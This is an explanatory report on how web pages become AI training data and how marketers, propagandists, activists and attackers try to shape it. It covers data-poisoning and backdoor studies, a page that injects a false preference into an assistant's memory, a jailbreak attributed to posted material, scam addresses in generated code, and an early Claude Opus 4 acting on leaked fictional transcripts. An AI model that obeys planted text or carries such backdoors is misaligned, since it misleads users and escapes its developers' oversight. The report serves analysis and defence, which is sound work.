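# Commercial and adversarial shaping of the web data that trains AI systems

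## How web text becomes training data

Language models are AI systems that predict text, and they form the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train a model by running trillions of words through it, mostly from the open web, and adjusting it until its predictions come close to what people wrote. What a chatbot tells a user about a company, a war or a medicine therefore depends heavily on what other people have published about it. Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can try to influence what models learn. Shaping is any attempt, including honest publishing as well as attacks, to influence an AI system through the text or other material that it learns from or reads. Planted text is text that someone put on the web at least partly so that AI systems would take it in.

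Several groups want to influence what AI models learn from the web. Marketers want chatbots to mention their brand when shoppers ask for advice, and they call this work generative engine optimization (GEO). Some governments want models to repeat their account of events, and flooding the web with propaganda for that purpose is called LLM (large language model) grooming. Activists who object to AI companies taking people's work without permission want to spoil the data. Attackers want a model that misbehaves in response to a chosen trigger, or one that works badly. Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, want to publish text that makes future models behave better. Text from all these groups goes through the same process between publication and a finished model.

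### From a web page to a dataset

Suppose a small household-goods site reviews an electric kettle, the Brindle (an invented brand), and calls it the quietest on sale.

First, a crawler has to find the page. Crawlers are programs that follow links and save copies of the pages they reach. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, and site owners can request that these crawlers skip their sites. Most open datasets start instead from Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007 that gives away an archive of over 300 billion pages, according to beSpacific's *Common Crawl*. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that a single release contains 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, all collected within two weeks. The crawler had never visited about a third of the addresses before. With coverage this broad, a small kettle site has a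 fair chance of being included.

AI developers usually treat the next steps as trade secrets, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes its Olmo models together with their data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes every step in making Dolma 3, the dataset used to train the model of the same name. The team began with 104 Common Crawl releases containing 252.6 billion documents. The last release was from December 2024, so a review posted in January 2025 would not be included.

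First, a text extraction program removed each page's code, menus and other surrounding material, keeping the main text. Rule-based filters then removed pages that came from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repetition, contained common spam phrases, or were not in English. After this, 38.8 billion documents remained, a loss of 84.6%.

Then the team removed duplicates in three passes. Exact copies made up 67% of what was left. The second pass removed near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, keeping only the most recently crawled version. The third cut long passages that recurred across the collection, leaving at least one occurrence of each. This brought the total to 9.7 billion documents. Someone who pastes one review onto a thousand sites may therefore end up with a single surviving copy, whereas a thousand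 differently worded reviews each count as a separate document.

The team used software to sort the remaining pages into 24 topics and score their quality. It had trained the scoring program with chat transcripts and plain-language answers to questions as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones, so pages that read like clear answers tend to score well. Within each topic, the team then dropped the weakest pages and repeated the best. In one example in *Olmo 3*, it dropped the bottom 40% and included the top 5% seven times. The team also raised the share of science, mathematics and software pages, but not of pages such as kettle reviews, after trials on many small models suggested that this improved test results.

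In the end, 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the training text, roughly one for every 80 at the start. An original English page was considerably more likely to be kept than that ratio suggests, because many of the discarded documents were copies or in other languages.

### Pretraining and post-training

The dataset goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Software cuts the text into tokens, units on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is near one and grows quickly as *p* falls. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, slightly in the direction that reduces this error.

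When the model reaches the words "the quietest kettle on sale is the" in the review, this adjustment makes "Brindle" a little more probable after words like those. The procedure doesn't check whether the claim is true. The adjustment is tiny, one among trillions, which is why so much research is about how many planted pages it takes to change a model noticeably.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Many developers now add a middle stage that uses less material, chosen more carefully, including questions and answers. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. People and other AI models supply example conversations for it to imitate, and raters choose which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers that score well.

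These later stages use far less text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which went through 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in the middle stage and 45 billion, or about 0.7% of the total, in post-training. *Olmo 3* reports that developing the base model took over 90% of the project's computing power. If a developer discovers planted text after training, the surest remedy is to repeat the part of the work that uses the most computing power.

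### How much of the data comes from the web

The open datasets depend almost completely on the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available to Dolma 3 and all those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other large open datasets. Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents.

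The 97% describes the pool from which the Olmo team chose. The mix that the model actually read looks somewhat different, because the team repeated some sources and thinned out others. The figures in *Olmo 3* give these shares:

| Source | Share of documents in the pool | Share of tokens in training |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 97% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 1.7% | 6.9% |
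| Mathematical web pages | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Scientific preprints | 0.04% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.07% | 0.04% |

The share of crawled material is higher than three-quarters, because the mathematical pages also come from Common Crawl and the institute's own crawler fetched the PDFs from public sites. Including both brings the share to more than 92% of the tokens. Most of the rest is code that programmers posted on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software.

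Wikipedia's tiny share of documents matters because early research on planted text concentrated on it. Wikipedia has editors who watch for vandalism, but most pages in Common Crawl do not, and those pages outnumber Wikipedia's in the pool by over a thousand to one. Document share is only a rough measure of influence, though, because other sites constantly quote and paraphrase Wikipedia, so a claim that starts there can enter a dataset many times through them.

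### What the leading developers disclose

Nobody outside the companies can draw up such a table for the strongest commercial models. At the end of 2025, the advocacy group Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI and Google had released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with only very brief descriptions of their training data. Two laws have since led to more disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic each posted new material in response to a California statute that took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary on an official template, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026.

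The summaries describe similar mixes of data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It lists Common Crawl, pages collected by GPTBot, non-public material from partners and other third parties, and conversations with users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings. It also lists work by hired professionals and synthetic data generated by AI models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

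Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same size band and nearly the same sources: Common Crawl, ClaudeBot, commercially licensed data, synthetic data, and chats from users who agree to share them or who send feedback. Anthropic also used physical texts it had acquired. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family and lists public web pages, users' chats with the Gemini apps, and synthetic data from Gemini 3 models. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark lists licensed data, synthetic data, and posts that people shared publicly on Meta's own platforms, Facebook and Instagram.

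None of the four companies gives proportions, so readers can't tell whether the web supplies half of GPT-6 Astra's text or nine-tenths of it. The size bands hardly help, because the top one has no upper limit. Maynard, a blogger who collects the summaries, found an open model with only three billion parameters in the same band as Gemini 3 Pro.

The template asks providers to summarize the top 10% of domain names by volume of content, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin assessed the filings, and its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most of those that use Common Crawl did not say which releases they took. By December 2026 the lab had found 80 summaries and counted 46 models that still lacked one. In AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*,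 small open projects such as France's Pleias and Switzerland's Apertus have the highest grades, while GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

Because of this secrecy, the makers of the Brindle cannot check whether their review entered a developer's training data, and neither can anyone who suspects that a government or a competitor has got something worse into it. Researchers therefore rely on open datasets as the best available guide, though an imperfect one, because commercial developers add licensed, synthetic and user material that Dolma 3's pretraining mix does not contain, and they do not publish their filter thresholds.

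### Who can write to this supply

Site owners have the most direct access. They decide what their pages contain and whether to admit crawlers at all.

Commenters can add text to pages that belong to someone else. Graf and colleagues simulated planted comments under ordinary web pages and found that a small share would reach the finished dataset. On its social networks, Meta began using European users' public posts and comments for training on 27 May 2025 unless they opted out, Fortune (2025) reported. That could include anything from a photo caption to a reply under a stranger's post.

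Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and an edit can end up in a dataset just by being in place when someone copies the encyclopedia. Outsiders can also alter datasets that are published as lists of web addresses, because each user downloads the content separately. If the registration of a listed domain expires, a stranger can buy the domain and decide what later users receive. Nicholas Carlini and other researchers demonstrated both weaknesses, and Graf and colleagues build on their work.

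Code contributors produce training data that AI developers value highly. The Olmo team had 137 billion tokens of GitHub code and trained on 409 billion, so the average file was used about three times. Comments and documentation inside a software project enter the training data along with the code.

Chatbot users can contribute training data through their conversations and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The companies do not say at which stage of training they use this material. If they use it in post-training, each item is part of a much smaller dataset than a web page is. Synthetic data is an indirect channel for web text, because the models that generate it learned from the web. A false claim about kettles that GPT-5.5 learned from a web page could, in principle, reach GPT-6 Astra through synthetic data, even if no crawler found the page again.

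### Three routes to an answer

The makers of the Brindle want an assistant to repeat their claim, and they can try three methods that are easy to confuse.

They can try to change the model in training. They publish the claim in many places and hope that enough copies pass through crawling and curation (the filtering and removal of duplicates) into the next pretraining run. If this works, the model names the Brindle without looking anything up, for every user, including users of other companies' products that run on the same model. Deleting the original pages afterwards does not change the trained model. The drawbacks are that the result is uncertain and takes time. Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cut-off for Gemini 3 Pro, which reached the European market ten months later. The delay can be much shorter. OpenAI collected some of the data for GPT-6 Astra as late as August 2026 and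 released the model on 3 September.

They can also aim at retrieval, in which the assistant looks up web pages while answering. When a shopper asks for a quiet kettle, the assistant runs a search, finds the review and repeats its claim. This doesn't change the model. The claim can appear in answers as soon as a search engine has indexed the page, and it disappears when the page does or when a better source outranks it.

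The third target is an assistant's stored memory of a user. Some assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, such as their job or diet. Suppose a shopper asks one to summarize the Brindle page, and the page contains wording that the assistant mistakes for an instruction to remember something. It may save a note that this shopper prefers Brindle kettles. Later conversations start from that note, even when the assistant consults no web page. The note affects only that shopper, and deleting it ends the effect.

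Someone who wants to know which route produced an answer can ask the same question several times from a new account with web search switched off. If the Brindle still comes up more often than chance would explain, the claim is probably in the model. If it comes up only when search is on, the cause is retrieval. If it comes up only in one person's account, the stored notes are the first thing to check.

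Few people run such a comparison, which makes anecdotes about AI visibility hard to interpret. Stephen Burns, who works at Common Crawl and repairs motorcycles on the side, wrote about customers who came to the garage because ChatGPT had recommended it. Either training or retrieval could explain the recommendation. In *From SEO to AIO*, Burns (2025) argued that the two interact. Retrieval can find a page that was not in the training data, but a model is less likely to search for a brand or recognize it as relevant if the brand was absent from that data. The argument is plausible, but Burns offered no measurements, and Common Crawl has since marked the post obsolete.

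Only the first route runs through training data. Its hostile form is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data to change a model's behaviour against its developer's wishes. Graf and colleagues consider attackers who want to reach a model's users with certain claims or recommendations, and attackers who want to make the model worse. Either kind may plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain phrase, the trigger, is present. A model with a backdoor might give sensible advice on kettles until a question contains the trigger, then answer with nonsense. Ordinary tests will miss this unless they happen to include the phrase. A belief shift has no trigger, so the model tends to favour the Brindle whenever kettles come up, even for people who have never heard of the brand and ask ordinary questions.

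That definition depends heavily on the words "against its developer's wishes." A thousand fake reviews are clearly poisoning, while an honest review is not. A thousand accurate pages that the manufacturer commissioned mainly for crawlers to read are harder to classify, and much of what marketers now do for AI systems is closer to that case than to the other two.

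## Security researchers and sceptics on how serious the threat is

Marketers who commission a thousand accurate web pages about kettles may mean no harm, but many security researchers think a malicious actor could do a great deal of damage by the same route. The sceptical case comes from caveats in the attack studies themselves, from the trade press, and from people who have looked closely at supposed incidents.

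### The case for alarm

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, is one of the fullest statements of the security view. Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry supported the project.

The argument starts with how easily an attacker can reach the training data. Someone who poisons it can publish text where crawlers will find it, without having to break into a protected system, as a hacker usually must, or get people to read the text, as a propagandist must. The developer then collects the text, cleans it and trains on it as part of its normal work. Users see the result in a chatbot's answer but may never see the source. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also considers this route open to almost anyone, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

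Nobody can read all the web data used to train a model. The makers of Olmo 3 kept 3.15 billion web documents, which would take a person a century to read at one per second without sleeping. Developers therefore rely on software that mostly flags text that is odd in some way, but careful attackers write text that looks normal. Hershkovitz adds that cleaning the data can make matters worse by removing small irregularities that might have revealed the tampering.

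Testing the finished model may not help either, since ordinary tests miss backdoors. Hershkovitz imagines triggers that occur only in a crisis, such as the wording of a particular military request, which peacetime testers would never think to try. Other organizations then fine-tune the model, training it a little further on their own material, so a single poisoned model could pass its backdoor to many government and company systems.

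Developers can try to repair a model by cutting out the parts that seem to carry the bad behaviour, or by making it "unlearn" particular examples. Hershkovitz considers both methods unreliable and calls full retraining on clean data the most dependable remedy. Retraining is expensive, however, and it helps only if the developer knows which documents to leave out.

### What the attacker can do, knows and wants

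Security researchers use a threat model to describe an attacker's abilities, knowledge and goals. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, assume an attacker who can add a fixed number of documents to the training data and write anything in them, but controls nothing else. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish this from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure and gives the victim an already compromised model. Someone who can only publish web pages can't carry out model poisoning.

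Laboratory studies tend to assume that attackers know more than they would in practice. Fendley and colleagues note that many papers assume the attacker knows how the victim will train the model, and can therefore rehearse the attack and improve it. An outsider doesn't know OpenAI's filters or its mix of sources. They have to publish their material, wait months for a new model, and then question it to see whether the attack had any effect. They could rehearse on an open project such as Olmo 3, but they wouldn't know how well the results carry over.

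Steering what users are told is one of an attacker's two possible aims, and security researchers call it a targeted or integrity attack. For example, a rival might want chatbots to call the Brindle kettle a fire hazard while everything else they say about kettles stays accurate. Such an attack can be narrow enough to affect only one group of people. Hershkovitz gives the example of a system that generally detects online extremism well but wrongly flags posts from one religious minority. These errors would barely change the system's overall test scores.

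An untargeted, or availability, attack makes the whole model worse. Souly and colleagues built a backdoor that made models print gibberish after a trigger phrase, and another that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In both cases, the attacker wants the trigger to work nearly every time and the model to behave normally without it. The backdoor also has to survive any later training.

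Hershkovitz lists governments and their contractors, business rivals, criminals, activists and bored hobbyists as possible attackers, with different goals. Criminals might want a bank's fraud detector to miss their transactions, while a government might be satisfied if an adversary stopped trusting its own AI systems. Hershkovitz also includes insiders, such as employees who label training examples, but they have access that a web author lacks.

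### Tay

The standard historical example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It was supposed to learn how 18-to-24-year-olds talk by chatting with them. Users coordinated to send it racist and inflammatory messages. Within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, Tay was producing racist statements and denying the Holocaust. Microsoft shut it down and apologized, admitting to a "critical oversight", but never explained exactly what weakness the users had exploited.

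Tay's attackers needed only Twitter accounts, which makes the case a clear example of the security researchers' point about access. But Tay learned from users as it went along, with far too little filtering between their messages and its replies. Today's leading models learn from curated text in separate training runs, followed by post-training. Tay is therefore good evidence that learning directly from strangers can go badly wrong, but much weaker evidence about what gets through a modern training pipeline.

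### The case for doubt

Sceptics point first to that pipeline. The Olmo team kept roughly one crawled document in 80, and commercial developers have good reason to be at least as selective. According to TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from*, large companies filter and review their data, which makes their chatbots hard to poison, while narrower models are more exposed. This argument is strong for gibberish and spam but weaker for a fluent page containing one false claim, because the filters are meant to keep fluent pages. The Olmo team's scoring program even favoured text that reads like a clear answer.

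Post-training is the next obstacle for an attacker. Souly and colleagues, whose experiments alarmed many people, write that they did not demonstrate a complete attack because they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. They call earlier findings on that question inconclusive. Whether an attack survives probably depends on what it changes in the model. Post-training includes many examples of how to respond to dangerous requests, so it could plausibly override a planted habit of complying with them. It seems less likely to correct a false claim about the Brindle, which the example conversations are unlikely to mention.

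The experiments are also small compared with the systems people worry about. When Anthropic announced its joint study with AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, it explained that poisoning research has tended to be small because pretraining is so expensive. That study found that 250 documents were enough to poison a model, but its largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the behaviours it planted in pretraining were printing gibberish and switching from English to German. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers thought the gibberish attack unlikely to pose significant risks in the most capable models, although they also suspected that poisoning was easier than people had assumed. Making a much larger model favour one side's account of a war, however the user words the question, is more complicated, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether it would take more documents.

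They also point out that developers who inspect their data and models have one advantage over attackers. The attacker has to choose the planted documents first, and the developer can then examine both the data and the trained model using methods the attacker may not have anticipated.

Finally, sceptics ask who gains from the alarm. Their best support on this point comes from Hershkovitz, who is not a sceptic but says that even the suspicion of poisoning may lead officials to slow down, overrule their AI tools or abandon them. If so, a hostile government benefits from a reputation for poisoning models even if it has never changed one.

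Security vendors also benefit from alarm about poisoning. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) announced a real-world case in *Poison in the Pipeline*, published on a vendor's page that also invited readers to request a product demonstration. The trade press repeats alarming versions of the threat. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* told businesses that fewer than 300 files can "mislead" a language model, based on the 250-document test. The models in that test produced gibberish, which would not mislead users.

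None of this makes the warnings false. It does make it worth checking the reported incidents one at a time.

### The record of incidents

Hershkovitz calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" in the memorandum's summary, but in a later chapter describes attacks on the training of language models as "largely theoretical in deployed LLMs". Of the memorandum's four real-world cases, one is Tay and two are demonstrations by researchers, including one on a statistical model for prescribing the blood thinner warfarin. The fourth is the Kremlin-linked Pravda network, where it matters a great deal whether chatbots learned its claims in training or looked them up online when answering.

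To confirm a case, researchers would have to show that someone planted text, that the text was in the training data, and that it changed the model's behaviour when web search was switched off. Usually only the developer can establish that the text was in the training data.

Many of the best-known stories of poisoned training data involve search tools instead. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes on a web page falsely ranking tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. No company pretrains and releases a model that fast, so the chatbots had almost certainly found the page by searching. When someone well known for breaking chatbot safety rules got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to recite obscene lyrics, some observers blamed poisoned training data. A researcher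 at the security firm Cato Networks told The Stack that the trick relied on the model's search tool. Activists also got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), but that is a search product as well.

In the vendor's case, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator say that DeepSeek's R1 model dropped its safety rules because it had trained on material Pliny had posted publicly. This reportedly worked without an internet connection, which makes the case look stronger at first, but they inferred the cause from the model's answers, and similar answers could have other causes.

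Much stronger evidence comes from code written by AI. In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader asked ChatGPT for a program to buy tokens on a particular trading site. The program sent the trader's private wallet key to a scammer's web address, and within 30 minutes about $2,500 was gone. The scammers had spread instructions for using their fake service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust.

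A single conversation can't show where ChatGPT got the address. In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) tested how common the problem was. They took industry lists of scam sites and had language models turn the sites' text into ordinary-sounding programming requests. They gave more than 265,000 requests to four production models without web search, and 4.2% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. They then gave seven newer models 1,377 of the requests that all four had failed. The failure rate ranged from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.3% for DeepSeek's V3.1.

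These rates don't show the odds that a typical programmer faces, because the second set consists of hard cases by design, and about a quarter of its requests mention a scam address or domain. Even the 4.2% comes from requests modelled on scam pages. Gemini scored better largely because it declined 40% of requests. Of the programs it did write, 22% contained a malicious address, close to GPT-5's 25%. Filters evidently stopped many bad answers without removing their cause.

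Chen and colleagues conclude that scam material has contaminated training data on a large scale. That is the most natural explanation, but they too inferred it from the models' output, and a model can make up a plausible address that a scammer happens to own. The scammers may also have been writing mainly for human programmers, with the models picking up their text as a side effect. Their finding is still the closest to a confirmed case, and the harm it points to is practical and current.

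The clearest demonstration that public text can change a commercial model was an accident, which Anthropic described in its 2025 safety report for Claude Opus 4. Researchers had published about 150,000 transcripts of an experiment with a fictional setting in which a chicken producer called Jones Foods had a say in Claude's training. The transcripts got into Opus 4's pretraining data without the instructions that set up the fiction. An early version of the model then sometimes behaved as if the fiction were true, mentioning Jones Foods or citing an instruction to dismiss concerns about animal welfare.

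The model did this mostly when a prompt used the transcripts' distinctive format or asked about animal welfare. That is close to how a backdoor works, although nobody had designed one. Anthropic then trained the model on better answers to the same prompts, which largely but not completely removed the behaviour. Sceptics can point out that it took 150,000 documents to cause the problem and that later training fixed most of it. Security researchers can answer that some of the behaviour remained even though Anthropic knew exactly which text was responsible, which a developer facing a real attacker would not know.

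A search found no confirmed case of outsiders deliberately changing a deployed commercial model by planting text on the web. Sceptics can fairly count this in their favour, since many marketers and activists have tried and would want to publicise a success. Security researchers reply that a hidden backdoor would leave no public trace. That is true, but belief shifts would appear in ordinary answers, where anyone could notice them. Tracing a shift to particular pages would still be hard while companies keep their training data secret.

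The disagreement comes down to several questions of fact:

- How much text written by outsiders survives the crawling and curation that leading developers carry out?
- How many surviving documents does it take to change something that matters, such as advice or political claims, in a model of commercial size?
- Does the change last through post-training as companies actually do it?
- When a chatbot repeats a planted claim, did the model learn it or look it up?
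- Can a developer find planted text, or the behaviour it causes, and remove it without retraining?

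## The case for writing and marketing to AI systems

Many people already write with AI systems in mind, and most of them see it as ordinary publishing with one more audience. Writers have always wanted to reach anyone who might pass their ideas on, and companies have always wanted people to talk about their products.

### Writers who want to be in the training data

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *You Should Write More Online* that people who stop publishing to keep their words away from AI companies are making a mistake. By stopping, they leave their facts, values and preferences out of future models, which will learn from those who kept writing. Gwern uploads code to GitHub with plenty of explanation and examples so that later models will be better at Gwern's kind of work. AI companies compete to make their models useful, so a little writing gets the writer help from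 all of them. Gwern would even pay to ensure that the website Gwern.net was in the training data.

Gwern also thinks writers should hurry, because synthetic data could carry whatever the early models learn into many later ones. In an interview quoted in The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, Gwern compared writing to "voting on the future of the shoggoth", a vote that people give up if they don't write. The shoggoth is a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories whose name has become a nickname for large AI models.

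Gwern's evidence is mostly personal. Some models apparently take on the character of a mentor called Gwern when a conversation turns to what language models are, and a pseudonymous observer called Janus traces this to Gwern's early essays on GPT-3. Few people have written as much about AI, so most writers probably won't become characters in this way. Gwern also concedes that publishing is risky for anonymous authors, because software can identify them by their style.

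The economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, is more concerned with the people who use AI systems. Cowen consults language models at least ten times as often as Google and expects others to do the same. A writer who shifts a model's answers even slightly can therefore influence people who never read the original article. Cowen advises writers to publish on many subjects and make their work free to read. He also suggests being nice to AI systems, in case they pass on a polite author's ideas in return, though he admits this is conjecture.

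The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, accepts most of this but not the flattery. Goedecke thinks a text's influence depends on how much similar text is in the training data and how well it fits the character that the developer gives the model, and that compliments affect neither. When people like to discuss an idea, they create more training data about it. Goedecke's best example is "glue work", a name that the engineer Tanya Reilly popularized for the thankless coordination that holds teams together. Far more people have used the phrase than have seen Reilly's talk, and when Goedecke asked GPT-5 about coordination work, it used the phrase immediately.

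The blogger Scott Alexander expresses stronger doubts in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*. He is glad when a chatbot refers someone to one of his old posts, but thinks this will matter only until AI systems can review the evidence as well as he can. Changing a model's opinions looks even harder. Even if someone writes a good essay in favour of atheism, AI companies will probably train their models to be neutral on a subject as sensitive as religion.

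But suppose they don't. If the model's view is roughly an average of everything in its training data, one essay has little influence among thousands of years of writing about God, and people who mass-produce text have the most, for example by publishing 5,000 novels with the same message. If the model works out its own view, a sufficiently intelligent one will think of everything in the essay and much more. The essay matters only if the model is somewhere in between, and Alexander doesn't know of a theory of how AI systems form their goals that would put it there.

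This is a serious problem for the essay on atheism but a much smaller one for Gwern's computer code. In pretraining, a text competes mainly with other texts on the same subject. There are a great many texts on the existence of God, but the programmer's notes may be the only record of why a certain program stores its dates in an odd order, and no amount of intelligence will recover a reason that nobody wrote down. Writing for AI therefore makes the most sense for facts, names and personal preferences that would otherwise go unrecorded, and the least sense for old arguments.

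No one knows whether early influence lasts. *The American Scholar* essay considers that each generation of models may amplify what the last one learned, but also that smarter models may rely less and less on human opinions. It compares writing for AI to voting in an election, which people do without expecting to decide the result.

Alexander also has a moral worry. He thinks some values, such as freedom and fairness, let everyone else live as they like, but a decent AI system would need those before it consulted anyone's essays. He considers the rest matters of taste that a liberal shouldn't impose on people in the year 3000. When someone with good connections at AI companies invited him to recommend a book for models to absorb, he couldn't think of one. Gwern's argument suggests the reply that models will pick up somebody's tastes anyway, so a writer who keeps quiet out of modesty leaves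 more influence to other writers.

### What GEO agencies sell

Companies have less trouble deciding what they want to recommend. For more than two decades they have adjusted their web pages to rank high in Google's results, a practice called search engine optimization (SEO). Generative engine optimization (GEO), which many marketers call answer engine optimization (AEO), applies the same idea to chatbots. According to Burns, whose motorcycle customers had found the garage through ChatGPT, people used to type two or three words and get ten links, but now they ask a twenty-word question and expect a single answer. A hotel listed fourth in the search results still got some visitors, while one that the chatbot leaves out gets none from its answer.

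Fear of losing website visitors drives much of the demand for marketing to AI systems. HubSpot, which sells marketing software, found that its customers' traffic from unpaid search results had fallen by 27% in a year, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026).

Some of the services agencies offer are routine but useful, such as tidying up websites, keeping the wording about a product consistent, and writing specifications and user guides. Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?* cites one research company's estimate that such guides account for up to 28% of the sources that AI search tools cite. Software such as Profound and Peec tracks how often chatbots mention a brand.

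Agencies also sell a presence on Reddit, a network of discussion forums, most of them run by unpaid volunteers. The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* reports that the SEO company Semrush found that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI tools cited Reddit more than any other site in May 2026. Reddit has licensed its content to Google, reportedly for about $60 million a year, and to OpenAI, so its posts have an unusually direct path to both companies' models.

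Mint's *Brands Suddenly Care About Reddit. Redditors Don’t Return the Feeling* reports that Just Reddit Agency offers 35 to 100 brand mentions a month for fees starting at $2,500, or $25 to $71 per mention at that price. From $4,500 a month, the agency will also get negative content removed or replaced. This labour should get cheaper, since a company called RedRover advertises "an army of agents" that write blog and Reddit posts automatically.

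Buyers should be careful with the promised results. Heather Campbell's *How Brands Are Increasing AI Visibility By Up To 2,000%* advertises a webinar about a brand whose visibility grew by that much in 90 days, which could mean going from one mention to 21. Google's John Mueller warned in 2025 that people who urgently push new acronyms are probably spamming and scamming. Reddit's communications chief, Adam Collins, also tells marketers to distrust agencies that sell Reddit as a route into AI answers, though Reddit would rather sell those marketers adverts, which earned it $762 million in the second quarter of 2026.

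AI systems may also lose some access to Reddit's content. Reddit has discussed cutting off Google's use of its content for AI, and by November 2026 it was testing requiring visitors to log in. In *Reddit Is Going Logged-In Only*, Brent Csutoras (2026) still advised brands to keep taking part in discussions there.

### Why firms say this helps users

The respectable argument for GEO is that chatbots will describe a company's products whatever the company does, and users are better off if the answers are accurate. In a survey of 1,000 consumers that Digiday cites, only 29% said they would take a brand's word over a conflicting AI answer. If a chatbot says that the Brindle kettle holds one litre when it holds two, a correction on the manufacturer's site will not convince everyone, so the manufacturer has a good reason to get the right figure to the chatbot.

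Burns made this argument more dramatically on Common Crawl's blog in September 2025, telling businesses that their content needed to be in AI training data. Children's Hospital Los Angeles, a leading centre for childhood cancer, reportedly did not appear when parents asked Gemini or ChatGPT where to take a child with leukaemia. Burns blamed this on the company that delivers the hospital's web pages blocking AI crawlers by default, which the hospital had not realized. The post advised businesses to check for such blocks, publish in English as well as the local language, and spread their content over several sites.

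The hospital example fits poorly with Burns's claim, in the same post, that models learn about absent sites from reviews, forums and other people's pages. A famous hospital must have thousands of those, so the missing recommendation could have had some other cause. But that claim strengthens the modest argument, because a company that blocks crawlers still appears in chatbots' answers, with its products described by customers, critics and competitors. Common Crawl later marked the post obsolete without explaining why.

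### From user guides to attacks on rivals

Publishing an accurate user guide online is uncontroversial. Companies can also join discussions openly. HelloFresh, which sells meal kits, introduced an employee called Katie to its customers' subreddit, where she answered complaints and passed on news of delays and recalls. Recho, an agency, tells clients to read a forum for weeks before posting, and to post only when they have something helpful to add.

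The soap brand Dove went further in early 2026. It invited Reddit users to try a hair mask and promised to publish the first 50 reviews word for word, including one that compared the smell to expired hotel shampoo. Brave Group's *The platform your media plan is ignoring* reports a "meaningful lift" in Dove's AI search results during the campaign, but gives no figure.

Other companies promote their products covertly. The Verge describes a thread on r/SkincareAddiction in which someone asked about a particular acne spray. A commenter said they hadn't tried it but had "honestly really liked" a similar one from Honeydew Labs, and mentioned its exact concentration and its acceptance by the National Eczema Association. The same account had praised the Honeydew spray in several other places, including threads about unrelated products. A member of the forum noticed, and the moderators took action.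 Nobody established who ran the account, and Honeydew Labs didn't respond to The Verge. This kind of promotion is older than GEO. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* had already described companies that used automated accounts for covert promotion aimed at Google's search results.

In the most extreme cases, companies try to damage competitors. Digiday's sources describe bad-faith reviews and false claims about a rival, planted in the hope that a chatbot will repeat them as honest opinion. Some victims respond by replying in the same threads to correct the false claims. Charlie Terry, who runs a marketing agency, thinks such attacks are much harder than people assume, at least against established brands, because AI tools draw on many sources. Paid attacks are also hard to distinguish from genuine bad reviews, so a company that complains of "AI poisoning"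 may just have unhappy customers.

### The biohackers and the peptide sellers

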